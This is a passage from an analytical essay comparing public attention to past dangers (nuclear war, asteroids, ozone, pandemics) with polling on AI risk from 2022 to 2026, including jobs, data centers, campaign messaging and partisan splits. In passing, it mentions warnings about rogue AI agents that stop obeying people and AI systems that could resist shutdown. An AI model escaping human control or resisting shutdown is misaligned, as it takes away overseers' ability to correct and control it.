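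The picture of the ozone hole may get too much credit for the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the hole had little influence on the talks, because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it. They obtained the decisive measurements around the time of the signing. The picture probably did more to win support for the stricter agreements that followed.

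Ozone loss felt like a personal danger because it could cause skin cancer. In 1987 the American interior secretary reportedly suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to regulating CFCs, and the ridicule that followed strengthened the case for a treaty. But personal danger is not enough to produce a fast response, as decades of slow action on smoking showed.

Substitutes for CFCs may have mattered most. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell replacements. Once American producers faced possible regulation at home, they preferred an international agreement that would also bind their foreign competitors. Consumers would hardly notice the switch, so the public never had to go through Downs's third stage, in which people discover what they would have to give up for a solution.

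Public worry about the ozone layer peaked after countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In 1989, about half of Americans told Gallup they worried a great deal about the ozone layer, compared with about a third in 2004. Few people think about it now, but nearly every country still belongs to the treaty, and scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

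Specialists had warned about pandemics for decades before 2020. In September 2019 an expert board set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) described a respiratory virus that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The public paid attention only during outbreaks. In October 2014, 5% of Americans named Ebola as the country's most important problem, and within a few months almost nobody did. Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds in December 2014, mostly for the outbreak already under way.

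In April 2020, 45% of Americans named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem. Unemployment reached 14.8% that month, the highest rate since the 1930s. This is a poor test of whether economic hardship makes people worry less about other dangers, because the pandemic had caused the slump and the virus was already a present danger. People did not have to choose between worrying about the virus and worrying about their jobs.

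By the summer of 2022, the share of people naming the virus had fallen to a few percent. Congress funded only a small part of the $65 billion plan that the Biden administration had proposed in 2021 to prepare for the next pandemic. In 2022 the World Bank and WHO estimated that the world needed to spend another $10.5 billion a year on preparedness, but a new international fund raised only about $2 billion in its first few years.

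The decline has continued. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that arrived fastest in 2020. The United States left WHO in January 2026. Other countries adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but postponed the disputed rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines. Some of this decline comes from anger about lockdowns and vaccine mandates rather than the boredom Downs described.

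COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and nearly every adult remembers it. People clearly focus on a disaster while it lasts, but having lived through it does not seem to hold their attention for long afterwards. Lack of experience is therefore probably not the main reason people give dangers low priority, since pandemics would now rank high if it were.

### What the cases have in common

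The table sets the two waves of nuclear fear beside the other cases.

| Danger and peak | What drew attention | American economy | What reduced attention | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, 1954–1963 | Fallout, Berlin, Cuba | Two recessions, then growth | Test ban, calmer relations, later Vietnam | Test ban and later treaties |
| Nuclear war, 1980–1986 | New tension with Moscow, the arms build-up | Deep recession, then growth | Better relations with Moscow | Missile treaties, some now gone |
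| Asteroids, 1994–1998 | Comet hitting Jupiter | Growth | Never a leading public concern | NASA's search |
| Ozone loss, 1985–1989 | Antarctic ozone hole | Growth | Treaty and substitutes | Montreal Protocol |
| Pandemics, 2020–2022 | COVID-19 | Sudden slump, then recovery | End of the emergency, fatigue | Vaccine methods, an unfinished agreement |

Every peak in attention followed an event that people could see or measure, though the event did not have to kill anyone. Specialists had already been working on the problem for years. In the cases that led to lasting protection, specialists or campaigners had a specific request ready: stop nuclear tests, search the sky for asteroids, or phase out CFCs. If the public has nothing specific to ask for, its fear may fade before anyone works out what to do.

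These dangers did not need a strong economy or a mass movement to gain attention. Attention sometimes fell because people had solved part of the problem, as with fallout and ozone. This is a sensible reason to stop worrying, but a fall in polled concern is not enough to tell whether people have become safer or just lost interest.

Whether a measure succeeds seems to depend more on the opposition it faces than on how many people worry. Nobody made money from undiscovered asteroids, and CFC producers could sell something else. Arms control had to overcome both military rivalry and a large industry, and it achieved less despite far greater public support. Strict limits on advanced AI would face obstacles like those to arms control, because governments see AI as a source of power and some of the world's largest companies depend on it.

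These lessons come from a biased sample. All four dangers became famous, and three are standard examples of successful protection. The sample leaves out warnings that never caught on, such as those about huge volcanic eruptions, and alarms that faded because the forecast was wrong, as with peak oil. Suppose all four dangers had a dramatic event before they became famous, but 40 others also had one and stayed obscure. The famous cases alone would suggest that a dramatic event always brings attention, when it would have done so in only 4 of 44 cases, or 9%.

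In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. It was among the most alarming nuclear incidents of the decade, but the public did not learn of it until the 1990s, so it did not help the nuclear freeze movement. A fairer study of public attention would start from a list of dangers that experts drew up before anyone knew which would become famous, such as the one the World Economic Forum has published nearly every year since 2006, and track attention to all of them.

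## How concern about AI rose between 2022 and 2026

Pollsters were asking about AI before public concern about its dangers rose, so we can use their surveys to track the change. Concern jumped in early 2023, lost part of that gain by the end of 2024, and returned to about its 2023 level by the spring of 2026. It probably rose again that September, after warnings about rogue AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and stop obeying people.

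### The jump in early 2023

The longest polling series on extinction comes from Britain, where pollsters have asked people since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and only 7% in February 2022, but it reached 17% about 15 months later, according to YouGov (2023). No other cause rose over those 15 months. Only about one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetimes, no more than before. Support for government contingency plans against threats from AI also grew, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023.

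Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about AI in daily life. The question does not mention extinction, but the answers show when the general mood changed. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It reached 52% in August 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Nearly all of the rise over five years came within about eight months.

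During those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and in March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. AI researchers and executives also issued two public warnings. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction at the end of May.

The polls cannot separate these influences, but their dates show that many Americans were already worried before the extinction statement appeared. On 3 April, eight weeks before the statement, YouGov (2023) found that 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. The share was slightly lower by November, so any effect the statement had on this question was either small or short-lived. In Britain, the 17% figure came at about the time of the statement, and the pollsters linked the rise both to the warnings and to programs like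 ChatGPT.

### The dip of 2024

YouGov's question to Americans about the end of the human race is the best one for tracking fear of extinction, because its wording has not changed. YouGov repeated it in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), in late 2024 (Nanji, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*), twice in 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and in spring 2026.

| Survey date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
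|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The recent surveys have a margin of error of about four points. Chance could explain the difference between 43% and 45%, but not the ten-point fall from April 2023 to late 2024 or the nine-point recovery after it. The comparison between 2023 and 2026 is less reliable because the surveys were conducted differently. The first two each took a single day. In 2026, the question came last of 30 about AI, after others on deepfakes, lost jobs and conscious machines, which may have affected people's answers.

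Gallup found a similar dip with a different question. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. So the temporary drop in concern extended to AI in general, not only to extinction.

The recovery also covered many different concerns. Between March and June 2025, concern about the end of the human race rose by six points in the YouGov surveys. Over the same three months, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose by about five points, and the share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose by seven. When worries about a technology all rise together, the most likely cause is a change in how people feel about the technology, rather than a new argument about one of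 its dangers.

Nobody has established why the public mood about AI improved in 2024. Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict it, since the alarming letters of 2023 were no longer new and a presidential election dominated the news. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, so fewer such headlines could have let concern fade. Researchers could test this by comparing the number of news stories about extinction from AI with poll results over time.

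Familiarity is another possible reason. People who had used a chatbot for a year without coming to harm may have relaxed, as the research on learning from experience would suggest. But Nanji reports that 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of everyone surveyed. Familiarity could still have calmed people if this group started out more worried than others and remained so as everyone's concern fell. Testing this would require a survey that followed the same people over time.

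### Capability gains that few people noticed

Concern does not simply follow AI's abilities, which grew throughout the dip. In the nine months after June 2025, AI agents also improved greatly, especially at writing software. Yet the shares of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence, creativity and face-to-face contact each changed by no more than one percentage point, and concern about extinction rose by only two.

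One reason may be that most people did not see the progress. In spring 2026, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at various kinds of work. Thirty-four percent said it was better at creating software, and 26% at scientific research. Only slightly more, 37% and 28%, expected it to be better in a decade. Many people evidently expect AI in 2036 to be much like AI in 2026. Gallup asked about some of the same tasks in 2023 and 2026. In 2026, Americans still thought AI did worse than people at all of them, though fewer thought so about driving, financial advice and medical advice than in 2023.

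Someone who uses a chatbot to look up recipes has little chance to notice that the same model can now do a week's programming. Capability gains may therefore affect public opinion mostly through what other people say about them, such as a researcher's warning or an employer's announcement of job cuts.

### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings about rogue agents set off a public debate, and pollsters quickly tried to measure its effect. On 16 September, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, probably based on the same poll. Quinnipiac's 73% followed two weeks later. Comparing these figures with the 45% from the spring doesn't show a rise, because the questions differ, and seeing "a risk" is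 a much weaker view than being concerned that AI "will" end the human race.

Polls that repeat a question are more informative, but their results conflict. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September. The national figure had therefore probably passed 45%, unless moderates and people without a political label were less worried than either group. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry after a week of warnings. But the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

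These results are compatible if the warnings made people more afraid of losing control of AI without changing what they thought of it at home or at work. That would differ from 2025, when attitudes toward AI worsened generally. It is also what we would expect if people had listened to the content of the warnings.

Whether the effect will last is uncertain. Studies of persuasion show that warnings can change minds, but provide little evidence of how long the change lasts. The study of the Harvard talk, for example, compared listeners' answers only just before and just after the event. Those listeners had also chosen to spend an hour or two thinking about AI risk, whereas most people who came across the warnings of September 2026 saw only a headline.

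Public trust in those who warn about AI could also matter. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This might lead people to dismiss the industry's warnings as salesmanship. It might equally make them more afraid, because they do not trust the people building a dangerous technology.

### Jobs, electricity bills and data centers

Economic hardship can make people give climate change less priority, but people who blame AI for a lost job or a higher electricity bill have an economic reason to take notice of AI.

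Large majorities of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but polls differ on whether this pessimism is still growing. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% expected fewer jobs, up from 56% eleven months earlier. Gallup, which asked about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% in a year. In polls for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, and in April, 64% expected fewer jobs.

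Fear for one's own job is much less common. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Earlier, in spring 2026, YouGov asked workers a broader question: whether they were concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay. Thirty-six percent were, almost the same share as in June 2025 and July 2023. If both polls are accurate, either the rise came mainly during the summer of 2026, or fear of obsolescence grew more than fear of smaller losses.

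When YouGov asked, only 2% of Americans said they had already lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and 74% did not know anyone who had. Most of the fear of losing work to AI was therefore about something people expected or had read about. In this respect, it resembles the fear of extinction more than campaigners sometimes assume, although people have seen other technologies destroy jobs and know what unemployment looks like.

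Data centers differ from other concerns about AI because people can see them from the road. By CNBC's count, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on 3 November 2026, most of which would restrict construction. They sided against the data centers in nearly every one. According to the news site Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

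These votes are better evidence of priority than a poll, because people had to organise, collect signatures or lobby a council, and then turn out to vote. But they do not represent the country, because measures reach the ballot where residents are already angry. The industry's losses therefore overstate the opposition it would face in an average town. None of the measures concerned whether an AI might escape human control, and residents would have had most of the same complaints about a data center that was not used for AI.

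### Economic stress and AI concern at the same time

Gallup also found confidence in the economy at its weakest since 2022, while worry about AI was rising. If money trouble simply crowded out concern about remote dangers, worry about AI should have fallen. Americans were also gloomier about the economy in the spring of 2023, when concern about AI was high, than in late 2024, when that concern was low.

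Six readings of the YouGov question are far too few to show that economic stress makes people fear AI, because they can't separate the effect of the economy from that of everything else that changed, including the warnings, the technology and the party in power. Fear of AI may also make people more pessimistic about the economy, since anyone who expects AI to take millions of jobs has a reason to lose confidence in it. Or people who feel bad about the country's direction may give gloomy answers to both questions.

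If economic stress were causing the concern about AI, people under more stress should be more concerned. In spring 2026, 49% of Americans with family incomes below $50,000 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 43% of those with $100,000 or more. This difference fits the stress explanation, but the groups had only 410 and 254 people, so it could easily be due to chance. The result is still some evidence against the idea that poorer people are too preoccupied to worry about extinction.

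Workers' fear of losing their own jobs to AI also doesn't closely track fear of extinction. The share of workers worried about AI taking their job or hours was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. Both fears may have dipped together in late 2024, since Nanji reports that 72% were not concerned about AI taking their job or hours in the same survey that found only 36% worried about extinction. But the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, even though concern about extinction was higher at the end of that period than in the winter.

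Surveys that return to the same people could do better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 Americans a set of core questions about AI in February and March 2026, and asked a largely overlapping group the same questions in June and July. A third round after September could compare people who had lost work in the meantime with people who had lived through the same warnings but had not lost work.

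### Whether campaigners should lead with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should appeal to economic concerns. They cite their own test, in which messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. They also used a survey in five countries to identify the groups most open to such messages, including "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians".

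They reason that people act on threats they can connect to their own lives, so messages about work and family will bring in more supporters than messages about extinction. They expect a large movement to make AI matter in elections, and politicians will then want to pass laws on AI, including ones that reduce its most serious risks.

The message test supports only the first step, and only partly, because it is easier for people to say a message would persuade them than to go to a meeting. The November votes support that step better, since they show that people will act on local harms. The midterm campaign partly supports the second step, because candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

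The third step is the weakest. People who want to stop a particular harm tend to ask for a remedy for that harm, which may not reduce the risk of extinction. Jain and his colleagues found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has advanced furthest. If AI caused the widespread problems that people fear, voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income. These policies might be good for workers, but neither would reduce the danger from an AI more capable than people.

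| Complaint | Remedy people might demand | Effect on the danger from unfriendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Retraining, a basic income, limits on automation | Little, since companies could still build the same models |
| Electricity bills | Local bans, higher charges for data centers | Some delay, if enough places refuse and companies cannot build elsewhere |
| Harm to children | Age checks, lawsuits against chatbot makers | Indirect, if the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful |
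| Distrust of AI companies | Independent tests before release | Possibly large, if the tests look for loss of control |

The nuclear test ban relieved parents' fear of fallout, but the arms race continued. A government might similarly satisfy most of the people who are now angry about AI by lowering electricity bills and protecting children from chatbots, without reducing the danger of unfriendly AI.

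Defenders of the strategy can point out that the test ban also made later treaties easier to negotiate. If a legislature created an agency to check chatbots for harm to children, the agency would employ people who know how to test AI systems, and the legislature could later ask them to test for other things. Campaigners who talk only about extinction might never get an agency. The argument is plausible, but somebody would have to press for the wider tests after the original complaint has been settled, and by then, if Downs was right, most of the public will have lost interest.

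Polls suggest that worry about AI's present harms does not necessarily turn into worry about extinction. According to Gallup, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, the largest recent increase of any age group. Over the same years, their fear of extinction seems to have fallen. Besides its large survey of 3 April 2023, YouGov ran a smaller one that month, in which 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By spring 2026, the share had fallen to 43% in the younger group and risen to 44% in the older one. The groups are small, but changes this large are probably not due to chance.

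Anger may explain part of this. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. People are usually angry at somebody, and it is easier to be angry at a company that replaces its staff than at a machine nobody has built.

The wish to keep people in charge is a more promising way to connect everyday concerns about AI with the danger of unfriendly AI. In spring 2026, 57% of Americans were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, compared with 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race. Most were probably thinking of a computer that refuses a loan or an insurance claim. Still, a rule that a person must be able to overrule AI addresses both that concern and the central fear about unfriendly AI.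 Campaigners could test the idea by showing one group a message about jobs and another a message about oversight, then asking both whether they would support limits on AI systems that could resist being shut down.

Another objection, this one of principle, is that campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk about electricity bills are hiding their reasons. Voters who found out might trust them less. The objection is weaker against campaigners who care about both.

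### Party differences in 2026

AI was not a partisan issue in the United States until recently. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Political alignment and other personal characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. Even in spring 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned that AI would end the human race, a gap that could be due to chance. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%.

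By September a gap had opened between liberals and conservatives. From 2023 to 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned about AI rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Republicans became less worried about the climate when opinion on it divided, but conservatives' concern about AI has not fallen similarly so far.

The partisan gap is wider on broader questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in late September that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. This question covers every risk of AI, so the answers may partly reflect opinions of the technology companies and of a president who has supported them.

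Political leaders were sending different signals by then. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing, and wanted to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place, Common Dreams reported. On 14 September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. If politicians' statements influence public opinion on AI as they did on climate change, these should push Democrats and Republicans apart. But Trump also told reporters in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters.

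Republican voters have reasons of their own to distrust the AI industry. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest fall of any political group. In all three polls that the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, ran in 2025, voters in both parties overwhelmingly opposed having the federal government stop states from regulating AI.

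That opposition may be less firm than it looks. When YouGov asked a plainly worded question about the same proposal in spring 2026, 40% of Americans opposed it, 31% supported it and 30% were not sure. People with such loosely held opinions are the most likely to follow their party's leaders once those leaders agree on what to say.
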